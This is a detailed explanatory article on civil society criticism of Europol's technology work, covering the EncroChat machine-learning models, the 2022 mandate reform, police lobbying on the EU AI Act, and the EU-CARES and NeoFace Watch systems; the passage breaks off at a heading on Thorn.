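# Civil society criticism of Europol's Innovation Lab, the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security and police AI

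## 2019 to 2022: the Lab, the Hub and the first objections

Europol, based in The Hague, is the European Union's agency for police cooperation. It helps national police forces deal with terrorism and serious cross-border crime, mainly by collecting, comparing and analysing the information they send. It cannot arrest anyone, and member states decide whether to open criminal investigations. Since 2019 Europol has also looked for, tested and built new technology for police, much of it artificial intelligence (AI). This work involves the Europol Innovation Lab, a unit inside the agency. The Lab hosts the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security, a network of EU agencies and institutions that is also part of this work.

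Most of the criticism comes from two civil society organisations and their allies. Statewatch monitors policing, border control and civil liberties in Europe, and draws heavily on official documents it obtains through access requests. European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of digital rights groups that had 45 members in 2021. Statewatch belongs to EDRi and contributed to its 2021 position paper on Europol, so their agreement adds little weight to the criticism. Both organisations argue that Europol's technology work widens surveillance, takes place out of public view, brings police too close to companies and lacks proper supervision. Some of the work they object to is done by analysts who handle data from live investigations, outside both the Lab and the Hub.

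### One decision, two bodies

On 8 October 2019 the EU's justice and home affairs ministers gave their "overall support" to an innovation lab at Europol that would monitor new technology and develop common tools for the member states. The EU Counter-Terrorism Coordinator, an official who advises the ministers, had proposed something broader that May and took their decision as an endorsement of it. A February note from the Council of the EU, *Embracing new and disruptive technologies in internal security and justice* (2020), describes the Coordinator's plan for a Hub that would serve border guards, prosecutors and security agencies as well as police, with a budget separate from the Lab's. The Coordinator had first called this body a "joint innovation lab" and changed the name to avoid confusion with the agencies' own labs, but the confusion has persisted.

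Under the February plan, the Hub would run quick pilot projects like those of DARPA (the US defence research agency), assess the risks of new technologies, and build a "data lake" for police use. It would also work on "de-conflicting laws with operational requirements" and on changes in staffing and methods. The Coordinator wanted defence and space agencies, security companies and venture capital firms to take part. The list of participants also included the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees how EU bodies use personal data.

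What emerged was smaller. Statewatch's *Building the infrastructure* traces the Hub's mandate to the Council's internal security committee, which agreed it in early 2020. Under that mandate the Hub is to provide "a joint EU platform" for delivering "innovative cutting-edge products for the security of citizens", to help assess risks, and to foster the use and development of emerging technologies. It has twelve formal members:

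- Europol, the border agency Frontex, the judicial cooperation agency Eurojust, and eu-LISA, which runs the EU's large police and migration databases
- the police training agency CEPOL, the Asylum Agency and the Drugs Agency
- the Fundamental Rights Agency and the European Institute for Gender Equality
- the European Commission, the Council's General Secretariat and the Counter-Terrorism Coordinator

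No company is on the list, and neither is the EDPS. The Hub held an initial meeting in December 2020 and its first official one in January 2021. Its early work was largely projects that one agency led and others joined, such as a dark web monitoring scheme led by the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The secretariat kept asking for money and staff, apparently with little success, and Statewatch concedes that these shortages seem to have held the Hub back.

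The Lab serves only police. It opened in May 2020, according to EDRi's *Recommendations on the revision of Europol's mandate* (2021), and had four functions: projects in which member states develop tools together, an observatory for new technology, a network that includes industry and universities, and hosting the Hub. National police representatives steer it through the European Clearing Board. On Europol's organisation chart, the Lab belongs to the Governance Directorate. The analysts who search seized phones, message archives and case files for leads work for the Operations Directorate, and national forces can make arrests based on their results. Criticism of how Europol stores data on innocent people therefore concerns its operational side, unless someone shows that the data also went to the Lab.

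### Who supervises Europol

The EDPS has the strongest powers. It can demand any personal data or information it needs from Europol and enter the agency's premises. *EDPS inspection Europol Encrochat SkyECC #2* (Berthélémy, 2023), a request for documents, quotes the provisions of the Europol Regulation that grant these powers. The EDPS can also admonish Europol, order it to erase data or prohibit a form of processing. Before Europol begins a new and risky use of personal data, it must send the EDPS a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people's rights, and wait for an opinion. Lawyers call this prior consultation. However, the EDPS's remit covers only data protection, so it excludes some of the problems that can arise when police use AI.

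The other three supervisors can only ask and advise. The Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group, made up of national and European parliamentarians, questions Europol and requests documents but cannot compel it to change course. The European Ombudsman examines complaints about maladministration, including refusals to release documents, and can call for wider disclosure but cannot order it. Inside the agency, a Fundamental Rights Officer gives non-binding opinions on whether its activities respect fundamental rights. The 2022 reform created that post, and Europol filled it only in 2023. The EDPS was therefore the only outside body that could stop Europol's first experiment with AI.

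### The EncroChat models

In 2020 French and Dutch authorities hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that criminal groups used, and collected its users' messages in bulk. Europol's main job was to pass the material to the countries concerned. It also kept a copy of more than 60 million messages, according to *Hungry for data* (2025), an investigation that the outlet Solomon published with Computer Weekly and Netzpolitik. Analysts could not read that many, so by late 2020 Europol planned to train seven machine-learning models, programs that learn patterns from examples, and run them once over the whole dataset to pick out the messages worth reading.

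In October 2020 Europol informally asked the EDPS whether it had a legal basis for this and whether it needed a prior consultation. Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data*, drawn from the same investigation, reports that Europol then resisted the consultation, arguing that machine learning was not a new type of processing with specific risks. The EDPS opened the consultation on its own initiative. Europol sent an impact assessment on 22 January 2021 and asked for an urgent answer.

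The EDPS answered on 5 March in its *Opinion on a prior consultation requested by Europol* (2022), which became public a year later without the name of the investigation. It held that training models on operational data did require prior consultation, because the models could misidentify people or attribute behaviour to the wrong person. It could not tell whether the plan was lawful, because Europol's notification did not systematically describe the processing. The documents also did not explain how the models would reach acceptable accuracy, when Europol would retrain them, or what would happen if the training data contained errors.

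On bias, Europol had replied that it was using ready-made models that were not trained exclusively on police data. The EDPS considered this relevant but insufficient. Europol planned to train some of those models further, including the language model BERT, but had not explained how it would keep the biases in its own files out of them. It planned to use a face-matching model unchanged, relying on a reported accuracy of 99.8% on a standard set of photographs, but had not shown that the figure held across ethnicities and ages. The EDPS found the planned human checks on the models' output meaningful, though it wanted more detail on when they would take place.

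Europol stopped the work. Solomon dates the halt to February 2021 and suggests that the agency wanted to avoid closer scrutiny. The *DPO Annual Report 2021*, by Europol's data protection officer, links the halt to the EDPS's letter of 5 March. It also weakens Solomon's suggestion about motive, since it shows that Europol asked in September 2021, while preparing for an inspection, whether it could resume training. The EDPS wanted to see the safeguards first.

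Ten EDPS inspectors visited Europol on 27 and 28 September 2021. One team examined how Europol assessed risks, another how it developed and tested the models, and a third how it handled operational data. Their report followed in December 2022. According to Solomon and Computer Weekly, the inspectors found almost no documents on monitoring the training from the period when Europol was developing the models. After development stopped, staff wrote all the documents that the EDPS received, and these only partly reflected actual practice. Europol had not considered the risks of bias or statistical inaccuracy. Redactions make it difficult to check these accounts against the report. When Berthélémy, who works for EDRi, requested it in January 2023, the EDPS withheld its findings and recommendations, saying that disclosure would harm the audit. Berthélémy appealed, arguing that the fieldwork had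 ended in 2021 and that Europol had a legal duty to cooperate whether or not the findings were released.

Europol's analysts thought there was minimal risk of a model wrongly implicating someone, and the models never went into operational use. Europol told the Guardian the same about its own machine-learning models, according to SecurityWeek. No published evidence contradicts this, and no one has identified a person whom these models harmed. But the inspectors objected to how Europol had developed them. It had trained models on the private messages of tens of thousands of people before writing down how to judge whether they worked, and it had no internal rules that would have prevented the same thing in a system meant for operational use.

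According to the EDPS, Europol's "Data and AI team" selected and adapted the models, and Operations Directorate staff reviewed the results. No public document links this work to the Innovation Lab, so the case is weak evidence about the Lab, though it is good evidence of Europol's early practices with AI.

### The argument over a new mandate

On 9 December 2020, while the EDPS was examining the models, the Commission proposed amending the 2016 Europol Regulation, under which Europol had built them. The changes would let Europol exchange personal data directly with companies, analyse very large datasets, and use personal data for research, including training algorithms.

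The Commission gave practical reasons. It said that online platforms and banks hold data on crimes that touch several countries but often cannot tell which police force should have it, and that some member states send large files to Europol unsorted because they lack the tools to analyse them. It cited EncroChat as an example of what central analysis could achieve. On research, it argued that algorithms need real data to be precise enough, and that tools made in Europe under European rules would reduce dependence on foreign suppliers and the risk of discrimination.

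EDRi wanted lawmakers to delete the research role, the part of the draft that concerned the Lab most directly. Under the draft, Europol's own staff would assess a project's risks, its Executive Director would approve the project, and the EDPS would only be notified. EDRi doubted that an agency could judge its own projects impartially. One of the main safeguards barred Europol from making decisions about people based on research that used their data. EDRi objected that this did not protect the people on whom police would later use the finished tool, which might reproduce biases in the files used to train it. It expected such biases because police forces in Europe have a record of ethnic profiling, and it regarded technical "debiasing" as immature. If lawmakers kept the research role, EDRi wanted Europol to publish project descriptions, test methods and impact assessments, and the scrutiny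 group to have the power to end a project.

The objection to large datasets concerned operational analysis. Europol may process data only on certain categories of people: convicted persons, suspects and likely future offenders, their contacts and associates, victims, witnesses and informants. Europol told the EDPS in 2019 that it had trouble keeping to this list, and the EDPS admonished it in September 2020. The Commission responded by proposing to give Europol a year or more to sort a dataset, and to let it keep uncategorised data for as long as the agency was supporting a specific investigation. Statewatch's *Widening the net*, from February 2021, said this would legalise an existing practice, and remarked that the EDPS had been "highlighting a problem, not making a recommendation". EDRi added that the supposed exception would become routine. Europol's annual report for 2019 supported this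 prediction, describing data dumps of several terabytes per investigation as becoming standard procedure. The Commission had offered no figures on how often Europol received them.

EDRi objected on legal grounds to companies voluntarily giving data to Europol. Police who want a customer's data normally need a legal basis and, for much of it, the approval of a court or another independent authority. Voluntary disclosure bypasses these requirements. EDRi saw a contradiction in calling a disclosure voluntary for the company and at the same time necessary in the public interest, which is the test EU law sets for interfering with privacy. It also doubted that the EU treaties allowed Europol to seek data from companies on a large scale.

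Parliament's civil liberties committee had meanwhile asked two law scholars at Queen Mary University of London for a legal opinion. In *Strengthening Europol's mandate*, Vavoula and Mitsilegas (2021) shared several of these worries. They criticised the Commission for proposing sweeping changes before anyone had evaluated the 2016 Regulation. They called direct exchange with companies a "considerable paradigm shift" that needed independent authorisation and remedies for individuals, and found parliamentary oversight weak. They also noted that the draft never mentioned the Hub, and thought Europol might gain a near-monopoly on developing police technology for the member states.

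Vavoula and Mitsilegas recommended milder changes than EDRi did. They welcomed the article on research safeguards and accepted that using real operational data could be justified, but wanted tighter rules: synthetic or anonymised data wherever possible, an explicit ban on sensitive data such as ethnicity or health, and a binding document, available to the EDPS, defining the scope of Europol's research. They also accepted a period for sorting large datasets but wanted clearer limits on it. The study supports much of the critics' analysis, but not their demand that Parliament reject the central provisions.

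### The deletion order and the 2022 Regulation

On 3 January 2022, before the lawmakers had finished, the EDPS used the old rules to notify Europol of an order to delete data on people with no established link to crime. The EDPS (2022) explained that Europol had taken some measures since the admonishment of 2020 but had not complied with its requests. *EDPS Orders Erasure of Personal Data Not Categorised by Europol* (Riehle, 2022) explains that the datasets were so large that they had not gone through data categorisation, the sorting of people into the legal categories. Europol had kept some of them for years, according to the EDPS's answers to common questions about the order (EDPS, 2022). The order gave Europol six months to categorise or erase each new dataset, and twelve months for the data it already held.

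Europol protested that the order would impair its ability to analyse large datasets at the request of national police, and Home Affairs Commissioner Ylva Johansson called the potential risk "huge", according to Politico reporting cited in IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022). Agence Europe's *Ordered by EDPS to comply with deletion of personal data* reports a calmer formal reaction from the Commission, which welcomed the twelve months and read the decision as recognising that Europol needs time to process big data. The EDPS had accepted that Europol must examine a dataset before categorising it. The dispute was over how long that may take and what happens to everyone else's data in the meantime.

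The amended Regulation (2022/991) came into force on 28 June 2022, about halfway through those twelve months. It gives Europol up to 18 months to sort a dataset, or up to three years in justified cases, compared with six months under the EDPS's order. It also lets Europol process uncategorised data in support of a specific investigation, and under its transitional rules this can include data from before the reform. Statewatch had predicted in February 2021 that the law would be changed to fit Europol's practice.

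The Regulation allows Europol to use personal data in research projects under certain conditions. The Executive Director must approve each project based on an impact assessment that covers bias, after consulting the data protection officer and the Fundamental Rights Officer. Europol must inform the EDPS before the project starts. Staff work on a copy of the data in an isolated environment, may not use the project to make decisions about the people whose data they use, and must delete the copy afterwards. The Management Board must define the general scope of Europol's research in a binding document.

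Parliament's study had called for that last condition. The role of the Fundamental Rights Officer partly addresses EDRi's complaint that Europol would be judging itself, although the officer is a Europol employee whose advice is not binding. The scrutiny group gained a consultative forum on fundamental rights and a non-voting presence at some Management Board meetings, but no power to stop a project. EDRi's main demands failed. Europol kept its research role and the exceptions for large datasets, and it may now exchange data directly with companies. The research rules also do not address EDRi's point about the people on whom police later use a tool.

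The EDPS also objected, but only to the handling of old data. On 16 September 2022 it asked the Court of Justice to annul two provisions that let Europol retroactively process data it had stored outside a clear legal framework, as Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing* reports.

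## 2021 to April 2025: police influence on the AI Act and Statewatch's report on security AI

While EU lawmakers were amending Europol's mandate, they were also negotiating the AI Act, the EU's first general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and lawmakers adopted it in June 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI and permits others as high-risk, subject to requirements such as risk management and human oversight. Many police uses count as high-risk, so national police forces and Europol had a direct interest in the wording.

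Statewatch's report *Automating Authority* (Jones and Lanneau, 2025) argues that police officials used a little-known board attached to the Innovation Lab to weaken the AI Act. It also says that EU agencies were meanwhile building, out of public view, the means to develop the systems the Act would govern. The report uses the term "security AI" for AI used in policing, border control, migration and criminal justice.

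Jones is Statewatch's director and Lanneau one of its researchers. They worked mainly from hundreds of pages of documents obtained through access requests, and added open data and material from unofficial channels. They say they regard the developments they describe as largely negative, call their account incomplete and warn readers not to expect "smoking guns". Much of the report concerns other agencies, such as eu-LISA's plans to profile travellers by algorithm. Its claims about the Lab and the Hub mostly concern committees, plans and legal exceptions, and it documents few finished tools.

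### The Clearing Board and its Strategic Group on AI

In 2020 the heads of the national units that handle member states' contacts with Europol agreed to set up the European Clearing Board, on the initiative of the German Council presidency and Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office. The board meets at least twice a year, with one official from each EU and Schengen country. Statewatch's press release for the report, *EU's secretive "security AI" plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*, links the board to the Hub, but the board's terms of reference, which Statewatch obtained, link it to the Lab.

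Under those terms the board sends the Lab non-binding recommendations and decides which Core Groups to open or close. In a Core Group, several countries develop a tool together. Strategic Groups are more political and serve as "a forum to express a law enforcement position on specific topics". The Lab must join every group and act as its secretariat. Europol staff were therefore expected to support a group that took positions on a law that would bind Europol.

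By 2023 France and the Netherlands were leading the Strategic Group on AI. According to Statewatch, the group met at least 19 times between when the AI Act was proposed and when it was adopted, and the Act was on the agenda of all but one meeting. In March 2022 members were drafting a two-page position, while the Council working party handling the Act was preparing to discuss its articles on police. In July the group discussed a document drafted for that working party. By February 2024 it was discussing how the Act would be implemented.

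The most detailed agenda dates from March 2023. It directed members to the proposed amendments that would affect police most:

- a ban on biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their physical or behavioural traits
- the removal of the exceptions that let police identify people in public places in real time, for example by their faces
- a ban on systems that assess the risk that a person or group will offend
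- a ban on building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately
- the classification of emotion recognition as high-risk

The best evidence that the group had any effect is a planning document by the Hub's own team, which states that the group's contribution "triggered important changes in the Council position on the AI Act". The listed changes concern the Act's definitions, the classification of systems, remote biometrics, fingerprints, and the duty to publish which AI systems police use or develop. The Austrian Parliament's *EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security* (2023) dates the document to 16 February 2023, shortly before a meeting of the Council's internal security committee.

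The timing is consistent with the claim. The Council had settled its position on 6 December 2022, according to the presentation *KI-Anwendungen und der EU AI-Act im Bereich Sicherheit, Grenzen und Migration*. But the March 2023 agenda came too late to help explain the changes the Hub's team described. The next vote was Parliament's, in June.

Statewatch concedes that the credit cannot be verified from the documents. There are also reasons to discount it. The Hub's team works within the Lab, which served as the group's secretariat, so it was praising work that its own colleagues had supported. The team was also short of staff and was writing for the committee that had told agencies to lend staff to the Hub, a requirement mentioned in the same document. This gave the team an incentive to report successes.

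Governments also had their own reasons for wanting exceptions. Sweden and the Czech Republic, for example, were planning laws to allow facial recognition or similar surveillance. Jones and Lanneau write that national governments worked hard to weaken the Act's safeguards and that France played a key role. France also co-led the Strategic Group, so its officials may have argued for the same changes in both places, and it is hard to tell who persuaded whom. Ministers could also have learned what police wanted without a confidential working group, because Europe's police chiefs had publicly asked for exemptions in May 2022.

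The final Act was a mixed result for police. They kept exceptions for real-time identification, and the Act qualified its bans on biometric categorisation and on predicting offences. But it classes police use of emotion recognition as high-risk and bans the untargeted scraping of facial images with no exception for police. The agendas show organised lobbying over several years, but not that the Act would have been stricter without it.

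Jones and Lanneau accept that police lobbying is unsurprising, though the EU treaties give police no formal role in negotiating laws. They object that the public could not see the lobbying happening. They have good evidence for this, since the group did not publish its agendas, and Statewatch had to request them and received them with some passages censored.

### What the Act allows police to do

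The exception that has attracted most criticism concerns remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces. The Act bans police from doing this in real time in public places, but allows it for:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety
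- locating people suspected of certain listed offences

A member state must first pass a law permitting such use. Police then need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, but in urgent cases they may start first and apply within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results. Jones and Lanneau doubt that this kind of surveillance is compatible with democracy under any conditions. The conditions are nevertheless substantial. The exception matters more for national forces than for Europol because it depends on national law.

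Other exceptions are closer to Europol's work. The Act bans systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Police may still use such a system to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Jones and Lanneau interpret this to mean that police may not search a large dataset for likely offenders but may profile a person they have already singled out.

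The Act also bans inferring someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, but an exception for labelling and filtering datasets also mentions "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Jones and Lanneau think this exempts police from the ban. They rely partly on the Spanish text, which is clearer than the English. They report that the EDPS has warned against reading the clause as a general exemption.

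The critics' other main complaint is secrecy. Organisations that make or use high-risk systems must register them in an EU database, most of which will be open to the public. Systems for police, migration and border control go into a "secure non-public section", according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. Only the Commission, the EDPS and national supervisors can see that section, and the systems' makers do not have to describe what data they use or how they work. Jones and Lanneau accept that details of particular investigations may need to stay secret, but argue that the public should know what methods police have available. The exception matches one of the changes that the Hub's team credited to the Strategic Group, which concerned the publication of police systems.

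Supervisors can still inspect these systems, but Jones and Lanneau expect them to struggle. Data protection authorities, which already lack money and staff, will do most of the supervision, and the Act restricts their access to "sensitive operational data", a new and loosely defined category. People affected by police AI keep some rights to information under data protection law, but police can delay or refuse disclosure to protect an investigation.

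### When the duties apply

Accounts differ on how long police and border systems can avoid the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Statewatch's press release describes "a total exemption from the Act, until at least 2031" for high-risk systems used by EU and national authorities. *Secretive Security AI Agenda Sparks Concern Over Civil Liberties* (Pingen, 2025) repeats that date. Statewatch's full report gives two earlier dates, 2 August 2030 and 31 December 2030.

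The December date, at the end of 2030, covers AI components of the EU's large policing and migration databases, such as the Schengen Information System and the Visa Information System, if they were in use before 2 August 2027. Europol's own analysis systems are not among those databases. The August date covers other high-risk systems meant for public authorities and already in use when the duties begin. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the current text, shows that the Act's bans apply to both groups, so neither is fully exempt. Other high-risk systems that police introduce after the duties begin must comply from the start.

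In July 2026 lawmakers postponed that start. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. The duties for the listed high-risk uses, which include policing, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms.

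| AI systems | Date for compliance |
|---|---|
| Uses banned by the original Act | 2 February 2025 |
| New high-risk systems in listed areas, including policing | 2 December 2027 |
| New high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| AI in large EU databases, in use before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The amendment did not change either 2030 date, but it gave police more time to introduce systems that count as existing ones. A force that starts using a high-risk system in November 2027 now has until August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes the system's design. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply immediately. The change strengthens Statewatch's complaint about the long transition, even though its press release overstated the exemption.

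### The Hub's principles and its compliance checker

The EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security does not appear to have replied publicly to the report. It had described its AI work in its *Work Plan 2024* (2024), which its steering group endorsed a year before the report came out. The main project is AP4AI, a set of accountability principles for AI in internal security. Europol developed the principles over three years with CENTRIC, a research body at Sheffield Hallam University. The police training agency CEPOL, the Asylum Agency, eu-LISA, Eurojust and the Fundamental Rights Agency contributed to the work and helped validate it. According to the plan, the framework combines security, legal and ethical considerations with citizens' views.

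Europol then began building CC4AI, an online tool based on those principles. Police and other security agencies can use it for free to check whether an AI system they have or want meets the requirements of the AI Act. The Hub was to help test and promote it.

Statewatch calls this self-regulation. The principles are public, but only law enforcement authorities can use the checker, so outsiders cannot see its questions or how strict it is. Statewatch also fears that police will cite the principles and the checker to argue that they need no further outside scrutiny. It gives no example of anyone making that argument, and a good result does not exempt a police force from its legal duties. But in many cases the Act lets security agencies assess their own compliance without an outside body, so a checker that is too lenient could lead to mistakes that nobody outside the agency would notice for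 some time.

The Fundamental Rights Agency contributed to the principles, which weakens the suggestion that police wrote them entirely for themselves. The agency also belonged to the Hub's working group on AI and was due to study remote biometric identification by police. But contributing to principles is different from supervising how police apply them, and the work plan gives the agency no veto over the checker or any AI system.

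The working group, which the Hub calls its AI cluster, was part of a reorganisation in 2024. Europol leads it, and the ten other members include Frontex, eu-LISA and the Commission's home affairs department. After a short opening meeting in March, members met in April to discuss how countries were applying the AI Act, see presentations of AI tools and hear about progress on CC4AI. They met again in June and September. Statewatch learned about the meetings from access requests and noted that the Hub did not publish agendas or minutes. Even the work plan, which is mostly a list of projects and meetings, carried the Council's marking for restricted distribution.

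The Hub publishes some of its work, such as a report on its 2022 annual event (EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security, 2022). Such a report discloses much less than the minutes of its working groups would, but "secretive" is still too broad a description of everything the Hub does.

Several presentations at the April meeting dealt with bias, which AI developers often try to reduce by adjusting the training data or the model. Statewatch thinks this "debiasing" misses the larger problem, and draws on a 2021 critique by Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses, published by EDRi. They argue that debiasing "squeezes complex socio-technical problems into the domain of design", leaving them to technology companies. Statewatch says the same problem arises when police do the adjusting. For example, a face recognition system might be equally accurate for every ethnic group and still add to discrimination if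 police use it mostly on people they already stop too often.

This is a good argument against relying on debiasing alone, but not against testing for bias. The EDPS had wanted such testing for the EncroChat face-matching model. The work plan shows why evidence of equal accuracy can be hard to get. EU agencies buy biometric systems from companies and can do little to test them independently, so most rely on evaluations by a US standards institute, without knowing whether it tested the versions they bought. Another Hub cluster, led by eu-LISA, planned to measure how accuracy varies with age, gender and ethnicity.

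The Hub's shortage of money and staff also limits how much its work affects policing. According to the work plan, even the annual events are a significant drain on the team. The Hub can bring agencies together and promote their projects, but there is little sign that it can direct them.

### The security data space and Europol's sandbox

AI developers need data, and police data is hard to share. In 2021 the Commission announced a European security data space, through which police forces could share data for training and testing AI, but progress was slow. In 2022 the Commission offered to pay up to half the cost of an €8 million project to set one up, and nobody applied. It then funded a smaller project, TESSERA, which began in March 2024 with €1 million to study which data police could share, including photos, videos, voice samples and text from the web. Consultants working for the Commission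 had found that law enforcement was not a high priority in national AI strategies.

Europol's own plans were further along. It was developing a sandbox called ODIN (Operational Data for Innovation), an isolated computing environment for building and testing AI tools. A Europol document from April 2023 describes two versions, both open only to Europol staff. One would contain no personal data. In the other, staff could test a tool "against a live, operational dataset containing personal data", and tools that passed the required checks could go into operational use. The document also suggests that this version could become the core of the security data space.

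Statewatch describes the sandbox as "a digital playground for the police", but it is also a way of complying with the 2022 Europol Regulation, which requires this kind of isolation for research on personal data. Oversight of what happens inside the sandbox is the more serious issue, because the AI Act does not generally cover research and testing before a system goes into use. Until then, the main protections are the Europol Regulation's research rules and supervision by the EDPS.

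In January 2024 the EDPS met Europol officials, including staff from the Innovation Lab, to find out how the agency was applying those rules. Europol said it was drafting its policies and would send them, along with information about planned projects. It had sent nothing by 1 October, when the EDPS wrote to request the documents and ask whether Europol had already begun its research. The letter shows that the EDPS lacked basic information about work involving the Lab, but not that Europol had started a project without notifying the EDPS, which would have broken the Regulation. The EDPS expected an answer by 23 October 2024, and Statewatch did not know what Europol had replied.

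## 2025: Europol's undisclosed AI programme and its contacts with companies

In February 2025, four months after the EDPS asked in writing about Europol's research, the agency's executive director, Catherine De Bolle, told parliamentarians that Europol had sent the EDPS ten data protection impact assessments for AI models. Seven were for models already in development and three were for new ones. Europol has refused to publish these assessments. Solomon and its partners published the most detailed account of the programme that November, drawing on internal documents, access requests and interviews.

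According to Solomon, a binding internal roadmap from 2023 listed 25 potential AI models, including tools to detect objects, work out where a picture was taken, spot deepfakes and extract people's personal features. Solomon expects that police across the EU could eventually use such tools, which would put Europol at the centre of automated policing. The roadmap is good evidence of what Europol wanted in 2023, but it doesn't show how many of the models Europol has built. By late that year, Europol had set aside one of its priorities, a classifier (a program that sorts material into categories) for recognising images of child sexual abuse.

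The investigation gives the most detail about two systems in use, EU-CARES and NeoFace Watch. Both serve Europol's operational analysts rather than the Innovation Lab or the Hub.

### EU-CARES

US companies such as Meta and Google must report suspected child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit. NCMEC sends reports linked to the EU to Europol, which forwards them to the countries concerned. Europol's analysts used to do much of this by hand, and collected the reports only once a week. Since October 2023 EU-CARES, the EU Child Abuse Referral Service, has done it around the clock:

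1. It downloads each report when NCMEC makes it available.
2. It extracts details such as suspects, victims, email addresses and phone numbers, and imports them into Europol's systems.
3. It checks these details against the data Europol holds for its own analysis.
4. It sends the report and any matches to national police, often within minutes.

The EDPS's opinion of 20 April 2023, which became public in 2025, offers little support for Computer Weekly's description of EU-CARES as Europol's first in-house AI model. The opinion describes tools that automate manual steps, and in it the EDPS asked Europol to consult it again before developing or using machine learning. Redactions make it hard to rule out an AI component entirely, but the risks the EDPS identified would exist without one.

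The EDPS worried first that the reports themselves could be wrong. A criminal might have used a stolen account, so that the report named its owner as the suspect, or a company might have wrongly classified a picture as abuse. Europol's automated check could then add another mistake by linking someone to the wrong investigation. Europol rated such false matches as very unlikely. The EDPS replied that wrongly linking a person to child abuse would cause severe harm even if it happened rarely, and that automation increased the danger by raising the number of reports while removing analysts who might have noticed an error.

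Europol had planned to warn national police that reports could be inaccurate. The EDPS objected that this left the burden on the police, and that Europol would also keep the data for its own analysis. The EDPS told Europol to consider marking unreliable data on arrival, finding out how often reports were wrong, and getting faster feedback from member states. It also suggested testing the extraction tools, checking samples by hand, and alerting analysts to sudden jumps in the number of matches. Europol had to provide evidence of its measures before the system started.

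Europol agreed to mark suspect data as "unconfirmed", add alerts for anomalies and improve the removal of retracted reports. According to Europol's *Implementation of actions specified in the EDPS Prior consultation opinion on NCMEC* (2025), an analyst starts the removal process after NCMEC, a member state or another partner country tells Europol that a report was wrong. This safeguard is useful only if someone notices the mistake and reports it to Europol.

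De Bolle said that EU-CARES had delivered 780,000 referrals by January 2025, or roughly 50,000 a month. Nobody has published a figure for how many were accurate, and Europol leaves member states to judge the referrals they receive. The journalists therefore asked Germany's federal police about their NCMEC reports. Of the 205,728 reports received in 2024, 99,375 (48.3%) had no investigative value because they were not relevant under criminal law.

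The figure shows that a very large share of reports from NCMEC, which also supplies EU-CARES, can be useless to police. It is not an error rate for EU-CARES, because Germany receives its reports directly from NCMEC rather than through Europol's system. It also does not measure false matches, because Europol's cross-check was not involved. Some irrelevant reports may be accurate but describe something that is not a crime in Germany. If the reports sent to other countries are similar, EU-CARES is quickly distributing a great deal of data about people who have committed no crime, and Europol may be keeping some of it. Europol could clear this up by publishing the feedback it gets from member states.

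### NeoFace Watch

Europol built its first facial recognition system, FACE, in 2016, and by mid-2020 it had access to about one million facial images. After market research in 2021, Europol decided that a commercial product would handle growing demand better. It chose NeoFace Watch, made by the Japanese company NEC. NEC trains the underlying model, and Europol does not retrain it.

The EDPS (2023) opinion on the system describes how a search works. A reviewer first decides whether an image is good enough. The software then compares the face with those stored and can return up to 50 candidates. An analyst looks for likely matches, and a biometrics expert then reviews the full list without knowing the analyst's choice. If the two disagree, a third reviewer decides. Europol shares the result as a lead, not as a confirmed identification.

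Even with these checks, the EDPS saw a risk that Europol would process more faces and show analysts more weak matches than necessary. Europol had set no minimum score for a match. The EDPS wanted a six-month pilot in which Europol would record how each search performed, then use the results to set a minimum score and perhaps a shorter list. The EDPS also found that Europol had properly justified only operational analysis, one of the three purposes it gave for the system, and told Europol to specify whose faces it would search.

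The EDPS warned that the software might be less accurate for minors. It said Europol should either provide evidence of the software's accuracy on children under 12 or exclude them. Europol excluded them. This protects young children from false matches, but not those aged 12 to 17. It also makes the software less useful for investigating child sexual exploitation, which is the work of a unit where Europol says it uses the software.

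The journalists also question the accuracy tests Europol cited, which were two studies by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For one of them, NIST did not use "wild images" from the internet or video surveillance, which Europol would use. In a related report, NIST found that NEC's algorithm had an identification error rate of up to 38% on photos taken in poor light. The EDPS added that NIST had not necessarily tested the product Europol had bought, a problem that other EU agencies share. In a speech to parliamentarians in February 2024, the EDPS said that crime-scene images cannot always be good but that there must be a minimum standard, especially when police use AI (EDPS, 2024).

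NEC replied that NeoFace Watch had ranked as "the world's most accurate solution" in NIST's latest round, and that Britain's National Physical Laboratory had found no false positives when the system was "used live in typical operational conditions". Neither side's figures show how often Europol gets a wrong match. The 38% is a worst case for poor photos, and Solomon does not say whether those errors were missed matches or false ones. The British result concerns live use, whereas Europol searches stored images with pictures from investigations. The pilot would have provided the missing evidence, but its results are not public. In a request to the EDPS for documents on the system, Seara Rey (2025) noted that Europol's answers to the EDPS, from June 2024, were all blacked out in the public version. In November 2025 the EDPS said it was preparing an inspection report.

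In a November 2024 opinion, Europol's Fundamental Rights Officer warned that false positives could harm the right to a defence or a fair trial. The officer nevertheless cleared the system, and only urged Europol to acknowledge when it used the tool in cross-border investigations. That advice could matter a great deal to defendants, who can't challenge a match they don't know about, but Europol does not have to follow it.

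It is unclear whether Europol bought the software before or after these reviews. Solomon dates the contract to October 2024, but in December 2023 the EDPS had already described the product as "purchased" by Europol. The law requires Europol to consult the EDPS before processing the data, but not before buying the software. However, an agency that has already paid for a system has less reason to accept advice against using it.

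### Thorn

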